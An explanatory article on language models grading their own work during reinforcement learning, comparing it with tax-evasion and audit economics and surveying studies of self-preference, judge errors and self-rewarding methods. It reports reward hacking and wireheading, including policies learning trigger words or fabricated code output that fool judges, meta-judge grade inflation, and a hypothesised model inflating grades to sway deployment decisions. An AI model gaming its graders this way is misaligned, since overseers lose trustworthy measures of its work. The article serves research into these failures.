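# When AI models grade their own work in training, and what tax and emissions audits show about keeping self-assessment honest

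## What self-grading in training means, and the economics of a checked self-report

In self-grading, a language model being trained, or a copy of it, supplies all or part of the score that training pushes it to raise. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first fit the weights to a large body of text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, the answer receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule for producing answers.

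A program can check the answer to a sum against the known result, but usually no program can score a summary or a piece of advice. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model, called a judge, to do the scoring. When the policy judges itself, this resembles an income tax return or a factory's report of its own emissions, because the party that reports the number also gains from a favourable one. Economists have modelled how audits and penalties affect such reports since around 1970, and in 2026 several research groups applied those economic models to the training of language models.

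### How a reward changes a model

A model asked "What is 17 × 24?" can give four different answers in four attempts, because it picks its tokens partly at random. The right answer is 408. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for learning from such a group of answers. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table shows the advantages for the same invented answers under two sets of rewards, one from an answer key and one from the model's own grades.

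| Answer | Reward from answer key | Advantage | Model's own grade as reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +1.73 | 0.6 | −0.82 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.9 | +1.63 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 308 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.6 | −0.82 |

The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for an answer with a negative one, by an amount that grows with the size of the advantage. With grades from the answer key, 408 becomes more likely, but with the model's own grades, 408 becomes less likely and 398 more likely, though nobody intended this and the model has not decided anything. Two mechanisms limit each change. One caps the effect of a large shift in an answer's probability within a single update, and the other, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself.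 In practice the groups are larger than four; *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO in effect compares several answers to one question. Adding the same amount to every reward therefore leaves the advantages unchanged. If all the answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes almost nothing to learning. *RePO* (2025) describes this weakness for tasks that are too easy or too hard. In self-grading, a generous grade helps an answer only if it is more generous than the grades of the other answers. But once every answer gets full marks, nothing in the reward can bring the grades back down.

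A second family of methods trains on preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and shifts the model's weights towards the preferred answer without a reinforcement learning loop. A judge affects this training through how it ranks the two answers. If it overrates both equally, the pair is unchanged, but if it overrates the worse one by enough, the ranking reverses and the model is trained towards the worse answer.

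### Degrees of self-influence

Training set-ups differ in how much control the model has over its own reward. It has the most control when the grade it gives itself is the reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) built such a set-up. The model writes an answer and then, in a separate step, a grade between 0 and 1, and the update covers the tokens of both steps. Training therefore reinforces writing a high grade as directly as it reinforces anything in the answer. Africa and Ting also prove that, under their assumptions, giving the top grade always beats honest work. Their algorithm compares each reward with a running average of past rewards instead of with a group, so a top grade earns a positive advantage until the average catches up.

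The policy has less direct control over its grade when its current weights act as judge in a separate prompt, because it then has to write something that it will score highly. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained a model this way over three rounds of DPO. Since the same weights write and judge, each update to the writing can also change the standard of judging. Yuan and colleagues reported that both abilities improved, and saw this as the method's attraction, since a separate, frozen judge cannot improve during training. But the judging could equally get worse. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) likewise had one model write and judge its answers to school mathematics problems, but also compared them with the correct final answers in a hidden check that was not used in training.

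Developers can also freeze a copy of the policy at the start of training and use it as the judge throughout. This keeps the grading standard constant, but the judge also keeps the errors the policy started with, and over a long enough training run the policy can learn to exploit them.

A judge may instead be a relative of the policy, meaning a different model from the same pretrained family. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges favor their own family. The study used small models (1 to 2 billion parameters) from three families, Qwen, Llama and OLMo, and trained judges from each on one shared set of preferences. Relative to a more trusted score, judges rated answers from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than judges from other families did. But training against a related judge did not visibly increase the share of the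 policy's reward gain that the trusted score did not support. That share differed by only 0.002 between related and unrelated judges, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.10. This may be because a fixed bonus given to every answer in a group cancels out when advantages are computed. However, the interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect, and the study did not test judges that share the policy's weights, which are much more closely related to it.

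At the opposite extreme from self-grading, an outside check determines the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule for mathematics under GRPO, which is a reward of 1 if a verifier finds the answer equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The reference answer is ground truth, meaning a trusted answer or test that does not depend on any judge's opinion. The policy can affect this reward only through its answer. But the verifier checks only the final result, so a correct number reached by faulty reasoning still earns the full reward.

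Reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the intended task better, can therefore occur at any of these degrees. Africa and Ting reserve "wireheading" for one form of it, in which an agent interferes with the measurement itself. Their example of ordinary reward hacking is a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. A policy that writes its own reward can raise it without such a trick. The usual symptom is that reward and accuracy diverge. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a self-evaluation experiment in which accuracy improved at first, then fell sharply late in training because the policy had found wrong solutions to which the evaluator would answer "Yes". The reward kept rising throughout. When the model states numerical grades, the gap can be measured as grade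 inflation, which is the average self-assigned grade minus the average true score. In the table above, it is 0.70 − 0.25, or 0.45.

### The economics of a checked self-report

The standard economic account of such a gap starts from crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated the decision to offend like any other choice under uncertainty. A person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. With a gain *Y*, a punishment worth *f* in money and a probability *p* of conviction, the expected utility is

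*p* · U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · U(*Y*),

where U turns income into satisfaction. Raising either *p* or *f* lowers the sum. For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about average income, the two matter only through their product. Becker drew a striking policy conclusion from this. Police and courts cost money while a larger fine costs almost nothing, so if offenders are risk neutral the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. Becker also reported a common view among judges that certainty deters more than severity. Within the model, that can be true only if offenders like risk.

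In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to income tax. Sandmo later described the model in *An Evasive Topic* as a choice between two investments. Reported income is the safe investment because the tax on it is known. A taxpayer who hides income takes a risk, paying no tax on it if the authority misses it and more than the ordinary tax if the authority finds it.

The condition for cheating takes a few lines to derive. Let τ be the tax rate, *p* the probability that the authority detects the hidden income, and θ the penalty as a multiple of the evaded tax. A taxpayer who hides one dollar saves τ if nobody finds out. If the authority does find out, the taxpayer pays the τ after all and a penalty of θτ on top, and so ends up θτ worse off than an honest person. The expected gain is

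(1 − *p*)τ − *p*θτ = τ[1 − *p*(1 + θ)].

Hiding the dollar pays on average whenever *p*(1 + θ) is below 1. The tax rate doesn't affect this condition because the penalty is proportional to the evaded tax, so a higher rate increases the gain and the loss by the same proportion. Suppose someone hides $1,000 at a tax rate of 30%, which saves $300. With a 5% chance of detection and a penalty equal to the evaded tax (θ = 1), the expected gain is 0.95 × $300 − 0.05 × $300, or $270. The table gives the break-even probability of detection, above which evasion loses money on average.

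| Penalty as a multiple of the evaded tax (θ) | Break-even detection probability, 1/(1 + θ) |
|---|---|
| 0 (repay the tax only) | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

A tax authority that finds one false report in a hundred needs a penalty of more than 99 times the evaded tax. Becker's argument is that the policy in the last row works as well as the one in the second and costs far less to run.

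Sandmo shows that the same condition decides whether a taxpayer hides any income, even if the taxpayer is risk-averse. (Sandmo's penalty rate includes the repaid tax, so the condition becomes *t* > *p*θ, but it is equivalent.) Risk aversion affects only how much the taxpayer hides beyond the first dollar, because the sums at stake in that dollar are too small for it to matter.

Taken literally, the model predicts far too much cheating. If the penalty equals the evaded tax, deterring evasion would require a detection probability above one half, but Sandmo puts realistic audit rates well below 0.10. In *Why do people pay taxes*, Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2007) calculated that at observed detection rates and penalties, a taxpayer can expect to keep between 91 and 98.5 percent of each unit of tax evaded. Under the model, everyone should then evade some tax, but they cite evidence that about 30 percent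 of taxpayers do.

Part of the answer may be psychological. People may overestimate the risk of an audit, and Sandmo's extended version of the model adds a term for bad conscience, which works like an extra tax on the first hidden dollar. Another part is what *p* means. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) separates the probability of an audit from the probability of detection. Detection can be less likely than an audit, because an audit may miss hidden income. It can also be much more likely, for example when an employer reports the same wages to the tax authority and a computer compares the two figures.

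Kleven and colleagues also let the probability of detection rise with the amount hidden. If hiding 1% more raises that probability by ε percent, the taxpayer stops where *p*(1 + θ)(1 + ε) = 1. With a detection probability *p* of 0.1 and a penalty rate θ of 1, that happens when ε reaches 4. Even with no penalty, it can be rational to stop well short of hiding everything, because hiding another dollar raises the chance of losing all the dollars already hidden.

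### From the tax return to the training run

The parts of this model have counterparts in training, some closer than others.

| Income tax | Self-grading in training |
|---|---|
| Taxpayer | Policy |
| True income | True quality of the answer |
| Tax return | Self-grade, or the score from a cheap judge |
| Tax saved by a false return | Reward that true quality does not support |
| Audit | Check against ground truth or a more trusted judge |
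| Repayment of the evaded tax | Replacement of the inflated grade by the true score |
| Fine | A further deduction from the reward |
| Employer's report of wages | Separate evidence on the same answer, such as a test result |

Suppose an answer deserves a score *s* and the policy gives it *s* + *d*. The reward is *s* + *d* if no check finds the inflation and *s* − θ*d* if one does. If *p* is the probability that a check finds it, the average reward is *s* + *d*[1 − *p*(1 + θ)]. Inflation therefore raises the average reward when *p*(1 + θ) < 1, the same condition under which hiding income pays. An answer worth 0.2 that is graded 1.0 earns 0.84 on average when *p* is 0.1 and θ is 1. If θ is 9, the average drops to 0.2, the same as for an honest grade. The table doesn't include bad conscience. Its closest equivalent in training is perhaps the KL penalty, which penalizes a policy for abandoning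 the grading habits of its reference model, but it preserves bad habits as well as good ones.

Wang and colleagues used nearly this scheme, with a cheap judge's score in place of a self-grade. An unaudited answer keeps the cheap judge's score. An audited answer receives the trusted score, minus a fine *F* for each unit by which the cheap judge's score exceeds the trusted one beyond a set tolerance. Above the tolerance, one more unit of unsupported score changes the average reward by 1 − *p*(1 + *F*), which gives the same condition as for the taxpayer. Smaller excesses are not fined, much as a tax office might forgive small errors.

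In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) started from Becker and derived a slightly different condition. In their model, a solver gets a built-in benefit Ω from a persuasive wrong answer, for instance because earlier training favoured confident guesses, and keeps it even when an auditor catches the error. Honesty is worth more only if the probability of an audit, multiplied by the gap between the reward for a good answer and the reward for a caught error, exceeds Ω. With a gap of 2 and an Ω of 0.5, the auditor has to check more than a quarter of the answers.

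All these conditions describe averages, and taxpayers and policies respond to averages very differently. A taxpayer who reads that the authority will audit half of all returns can correct a false one right away, and Kleven and colleagues found that letters announcing audits raised reported income before any audit had taken place. Training changes a model through the rewards it has received. Agarwal and colleagues call an agent "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more probable, with no suggestion that the model reasons about rewards. A penalty that no sampled answer has incurred has no effect on the weights, however large it is. Likewise, the reward for an inflated grade has no effect on a policy that never happens to write one.

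This matters most when checks are rare. If the trainer checks each answer with a probability of 1%, about 96% of groups of four go unchecked, and in those groups the more inflated grade earns the higher reward. When a check does catch an inflated grade, the effect of the penalty depends on the algorithm. Suppose four answers all claim full marks they don't deserve, and a check catches one. If the penalty lowers that answer's reward to −1, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and GRPO gives the caught answer an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58. If the penalty lowers it to −99, the advantages are the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which the larger penalty also increases. In both cases, GRPO reinforces the three uncaught answers because their rewards are higher than the caught one's. Becker's idea of making up for rarer checks with harsher penalties therefore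 fails in this small example, although an algorithm that skips the division would preserve the full size of the larger penalty.

The contrast between taxpayer and policy may not last. Africa and Ting warn that a model with enough awareness of its situation could inflate its grades to influence later decisions about it, such as whether to deploy it, even where the grades earn no reward. Such a model would weigh consequences in advance, as Becker's offender does.

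## How accurately models judge their own answers

A language model that overrates its own answer may do so by mistake, whereas taxpayers in the economic model of tax evasion know their true income, so a false return is deliberate. Researchers have measured how often language models overrate their answers outside training, where a good grade brings no reward.

### Why checking might be easier than answering

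Self-grading can teach a model mainly when it judges answers better than it produces them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this idea to psychology, where recognizing something is easier than recalling it, and to computer science, where some solutions are hard to find but quick to check. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) formally defines this advantage as a positive generation-verification gap. A model writes several answers to each question, and a selection rule picks one. The gap is positive if the picked answer is right more often than a single answer would be. A simple majority vote produced a positive gap on three of the study's test datasets.

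In *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators marked each step in three models' solutions to very difficult mathematics problems, and each model then judged its own steps. The models' judgments were consistently right more often than their steps were. If a model had approved every step, the two rates would have been equal, so the models could tell at least some of their good steps from their bad ones.

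The advantage shrinks when checking an answer means solving the problem again. Substituting a proposed solution into an equation is quick, but there is no similar shortcut for checking an answer about a medical scan. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a new prompt. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much. When the first answer was wrong, the second matched it or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time.

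*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy rises when only the answers a judge accepts are kept. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Then 0.54/(0.54 + 0.20), or 73%, of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 percentage points. If the judge accepts 90% of the wrong answers too, the gain is zero. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, the gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. Models that solved problems better were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that newer reasoning models have much less to gain from a later check because they already check themselves while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers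 but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output above equally good output from others, as distinct from leniency towards everyone. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a human, without being told who wrote which. They ran every comparison in both orders, because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%. The models tended to prefer their own summaries. Quality alone can't explain this, since two models comparing the same pair would each favour their own.

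GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after further training on 500 examples. Models that were better at recognizing their own text also favoured it more. Panickssery and colleagues took this as evidence that recognition causes the preference, though they acknowledged that the correlation could not prove it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that models favor their own answers because the text is familiar to them. They used conversations in which people had chosen between answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight models tested. It may overstate the bias, since people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238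 pairs and the few it lost may have been close. Wataoka and colleagues then measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a model. Most judges scored low-perplexity text more generously than people did, whether or not they had generated it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so the text benefits from this tendency. They couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest bias.

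Later evidence suggests that familiarity explains only part of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts that were all highly familiar to the judge. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no bias, was still 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions. It was 1.88 for programming outputs that the judge recognized as its own.

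### Separating bias from quality and from guesswork

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. In mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to another model's and only one of the two was right, its own was right about 97% of the time. A low self-grade matters most when the model's own answer is wrong and the other model's is right. Such cases are rare for a strong model, but in them Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time.

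Even that 86% may not be favouritism. A judge that can't solve a problem has to guess which answer is right, and will sometimes pick its own. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from a different model and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement. Across 37,448 comparisons, this kind of uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The table gives examples from their replications of earlier experiments.

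| Judge and task | Preference for own inferior answer | Left after the control (percentage points) | Inferior answers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

The last row comes from a repeat of the 2024 summary experiment, in which GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than it favoured those of other models. Larger models kept more of the bias, but those figures rest on few wrong answers because large models make fewer mistakes. Chen and colleagues had found that reasoning at length before the verdict reduced the bias, but Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent effect with the control in place.

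Jin and colleagues did find a clear link between judge and author in medical images. All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times higher after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. A judge that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own. The two results may be compatible, because a model that misreads a scan will probably misread it again when checking, which produces the same pattern without any favouritism.

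Models judge an answer differently depending on who they are told wrote it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know the author. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false, and labelling it as another's lowered the score. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs that the prompt attributed to another model. Developers can remove this part of the bias by hiding the author, but the judge may still be uncertain whether an answer is right. A wrong answer that the judge accepts earns the same reward whether the cause is bias or uncertainty.

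### Catching errors and stating confidence

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models notice mistakes without being asked to look for them. It placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier output. Many models corrected the user's error but not their own. The study's blind-spot rate, which would be 100% for a model that fixed none of the errors in its own output, was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model of mid-2025. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5% for fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut that rate by 89.3%, so the models could often find the error but didn't start looking. A separate grading prompt may help in the same way, because it explicitly asks for a check. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026)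 found that training also made even small models much more accurate at checking their own solutions.

A model can also grade itself by stating how confident it is in an answer. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time, a grade inflation of 0.16. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better than older ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that overconfidence also tends to grow with difficulty.

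Training can greatly improve calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.523 to 0.045, while accuracy rose from 0.345 to 0.358. But self-grading also requires grades that differ between right and wrong answers to the same question. A model that is right on 80% of questions and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet under GRPO its grades would give every answer in a group an advantage of zero. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even after calibration training, stated confidences cluster on a few values that right and wrong answers share.

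### Which errors grow in training

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that the kind of error a judge makes mattered more than how often it makes errors. A judge's error rate before training is therefore not enough to predict how much harm its errors will do.

When a judge's errors are random, their probability depends only on whether the answer is right. If the judge accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, a wrong answer earns an average reward of *a* and a right one earns 1 − *b*, a difference of 1 − *a* − *b*. With *a* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.1, right answers earn 0.6 more than wrong ones, so training still favors right answers, but with a weaker signal. A fixed bias, such as an extra 0.1 for every answer in a group, cancels out when those answers are compared with each other.

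Exploitable error depends on a feature of the answer that the policy can learn to produce. Suppose a judge accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly", and one of four wrong answers contains it. That answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. The update makes "Certainly" more likely, so the judge accepts more wrong answers in the next round, which reinforces the word again. Random errors don't build up like this because the wrong answers that benefit have no feature in common.

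Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted faults of this kind in an otherwise perfect checker and trained small models on sums with decimals. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. Gupta and Joshi give final accuracies of 85.6% with no fault, 64.3% when the checker accepted anything containing "Certainly", and 0.6% when the word was "python". The model mostly added "Certainly" to valid arithmetic, but with "python" it wrote code and made up the output. In another test, the checker accepted answers within a margin of the right one, and its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Accepting errors on only one side of the right answer gave a lower false-positive rate at the start but a worse final result.

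Random errors in rewards can harm training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error. According to Gupta and Joshi, its false labels were the model's own wrong answers, so the errors were not random. Self-grading produces similar errors when a model marks its own mistakes as right.

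The kinship experiment by Wang and colleagues shows both a fixed bias and exploitable errors. They optimized answers against small judges from different model families, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing up to 256 answers and keeping the one the judge scored highest. They used two larger reward models as the standard of true quality.

Judges scored answers from their own model family slightly higher. This bias was present before any selection and barely changed as the number of answers grew to 256. The amount of data used to train the judge mattered far more. When Wang and colleagues selected the best of 64 answers, 42% of the gain in the judge's score was unearned for judges trained on 5,000 preference pairs, 25% for 20,000 pairs and 17% for 80,000. Model family never changed this share by more than 2.7 percentage points. These figures come from selection, so reinforcement learning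 might give different ones.

Reinforcement learning increased the behaviors that a judge scored higher. The Llama judge rewarded displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up, and Qwen policies trained against it left 67% of simple factual questions unanswered, up from 10% before training. Neither judge detected when an answer repeated a user's mistaken suggestion, but neither scored such answers higher, and they did not become more common.

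When a model grades its own answers, they all come from the same policy, but some are more typical of it than others. A preference for familiar text would reward the more typical answers and could make them even more typical, whether or not they are correct. The judge's accuracy can also change as the answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge working without reference answers whose false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the models it checked became stronger. Nobody has yet measured directly how much static tests understate exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

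## Self-Rewarding Language Models and the methods that followed

Since 2024, several groups have reported large gains from models that grade their own work, even though the models make errors in grading. In most of these experiments, the model had outside help, such as examples of human grading, criteria written by experts, or a trusted test that determined when training stopped.

### The original method

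In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues started with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They first trained it on two small datasets drawn from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. One contained 3,200 prompts with human-written answers. The other contained 1,630 examples of grading written by a model. Yuan and colleagues kept only the examples whose grades put the answers in the same order as the human rankings.

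The model then went through a loop:

1. A language model writes new prompts, with existing prompts as examples.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of 5 three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair. If their scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair.
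5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the loop starts again with the new model.

In the main experiments a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, did the first step, although Yuan and colleagues found that the model in training could do it too. The grading followed a written rubric that awarded one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Before any training on grading, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this rubric, but on only 26.6% with one that described five levels of quality.

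The table shows the three rounds. The first was ordinary training on the human data, so the model's own grades affected only the second and third. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of 805 prompts in which GPT-4 compares the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Round | Training data | Win rate | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human examples | 9.94% | 78.7% |
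| 2 | 3,964 self-graded pairs | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 6,942 self-graded pairs | 20.44% | 81.7% |

After the third round, the model ranked above two leading models of the time, Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4. Some of the gain may be due to length, because answers in round 3 were 2.3 times as long as in round 1 and AI judges tend to favour long answers. However, the researchers also preferred the later rounds when they compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written which.

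The model also became a better judge, although the self-graded rounds contained no new examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading by a rubric is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at grading. But most of the improvement came from the human-filtered examples, which raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two self-graded rounds together added 3 percentage points.

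Claude 2, a separate model, helped decide how long each round lasted. Every 200 steps, it compared the latest answers from the model being trained to 253 validation prompts with those from the previous checkpoint (a saved version of that model). The method did little to improve mathematical ability. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 60.3% after round 1 to 57.7% after round 3.

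### Judging the judgments

Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that this happens quickly because the method trains the model to answer and improves its judging only as a side effect. Once the judging stops improving, training on its scores soon stops improving the answers, and the model may start to exploit errors in the scoring.

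Wu and colleagues therefore gave the model a third role, the meta-judge, which judges its own judgments. For each prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers and graded each 11 times. They selected the answer whose grades varied most, and the model compared the judgments of that answer two at a time, choosing which applied the rubric more accurately. They converted the results into ratings, as in chess, and paired the highest-rated judgment with the lowest-rated. They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of judgments as well as pairs of answers. To stop answers from growing longer, they used the shortest high-scoring answer as the preferred one and the longest low-scoring answer as the rejected one.

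The table compares this method with ordinary self-rewarding. Both start from the same model and use the same length control. Arena-Hard is a test with harder prompts.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, meta-rewarding | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 22.9% | 22.9% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
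| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

Ordinary self-rewarding had almost stopped improving by the fourth round, while meta-rewarding gained another 4 points on AlpacaEval. The Arena-Hard evidence is weaker because the final difference of 1.8 points is smaller than the margin of error of about 2 points on each score.

Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds, because the meta-judge had developed a bias. When two judgments gave different grades, it chose the one with the higher grade 63.0% of the time at first and 97.7% of the time one round later. Training on these choices raised the judge's average grade from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The starting model had written all the answers in this comparison, so the whole increase was grade inflation. Grades this close to the maximum left little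 room to separate good answers from better ones. The judge began to give fractional grades such as 4.75 and 4.9, which preserved some of the differences, although the rubric allowed only whole numbers.

Much of the improvement in judging again came from the human examples of grading. On pairs of its own answers, the model's agreement with GPT-4 (excluding ties) rose from 61.0% to 73.5% after training on those examples, and to 79.3% after four rounds of meta-rewarding. Ordinary self-rewarding reached 78.4%, so the meta-judge made little difference by the end. Agreement with human rankings rose in the early rounds, but the improvement did not last.

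*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) also makes a theoretical case for self-rewarding. It offers guarantees for repeated rounds of training when the reward favours answers to which the model already assigns a high probability. Training on this reward makes the model more consistent, which helps if its most likely answers tend to be right. The guarantees don't cover a model that grades its answers by a written rubric.

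### Mathematics without an answer key

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods performed poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (2025), later retitled *RLSR*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues chose problems that are easier to check than to solve. One was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, (7 × 3) − 2 is a solution.

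Simonds and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO and used a frozen copy of it as the judge. The judge saw only the final answer, so a persuasive explanation could not influence it, and it replied "correct" or "incorrect". They tried four versions of the judging prompt. With all four, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers early in training. With three of them, the model being trained later found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the reward no longer matched the true score. This did not happen with the fourth prompt, which was the most explicit. Training with that prompt raised performance by about 20% over the starting model, roughly as much as training with a program that checked the arithmetic.

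Simonds and colleagues did not use an answer key to compute the reward, but they did use one to develop the judge. They revised the judge's prompt to reduce the number of wrong answers it accepted, and used a program that could check every answer to see when a prompt failed. In a field without such a program, it would be much harder to tell the good prompt from the other three.

On simple integration problems, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones. The model still improved, although the judge's false-positive rate rose gradually during training. Simonds and colleagues then trained the model on 9,000 synthetic variants of problems from the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a mathematics competition. Its score on the exam rose by 8% to 43%, against 42% for the much larger GPT-4o, and then stopped improving. They suspect that the frozen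 judge limited further gains. The exam has only 20 questions, so the 1-point lead over GPT-4o means little, and the training problems were based on the exam itself.

In another experiment, GPT-4o judged a model that already outscored it on these problems, 50% to 42%. After training, that model reached 67%. GPT-4o was also harder to fool than Qwen and less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether models' ability to exploit judges will improve faster than judges' ability to detect it.

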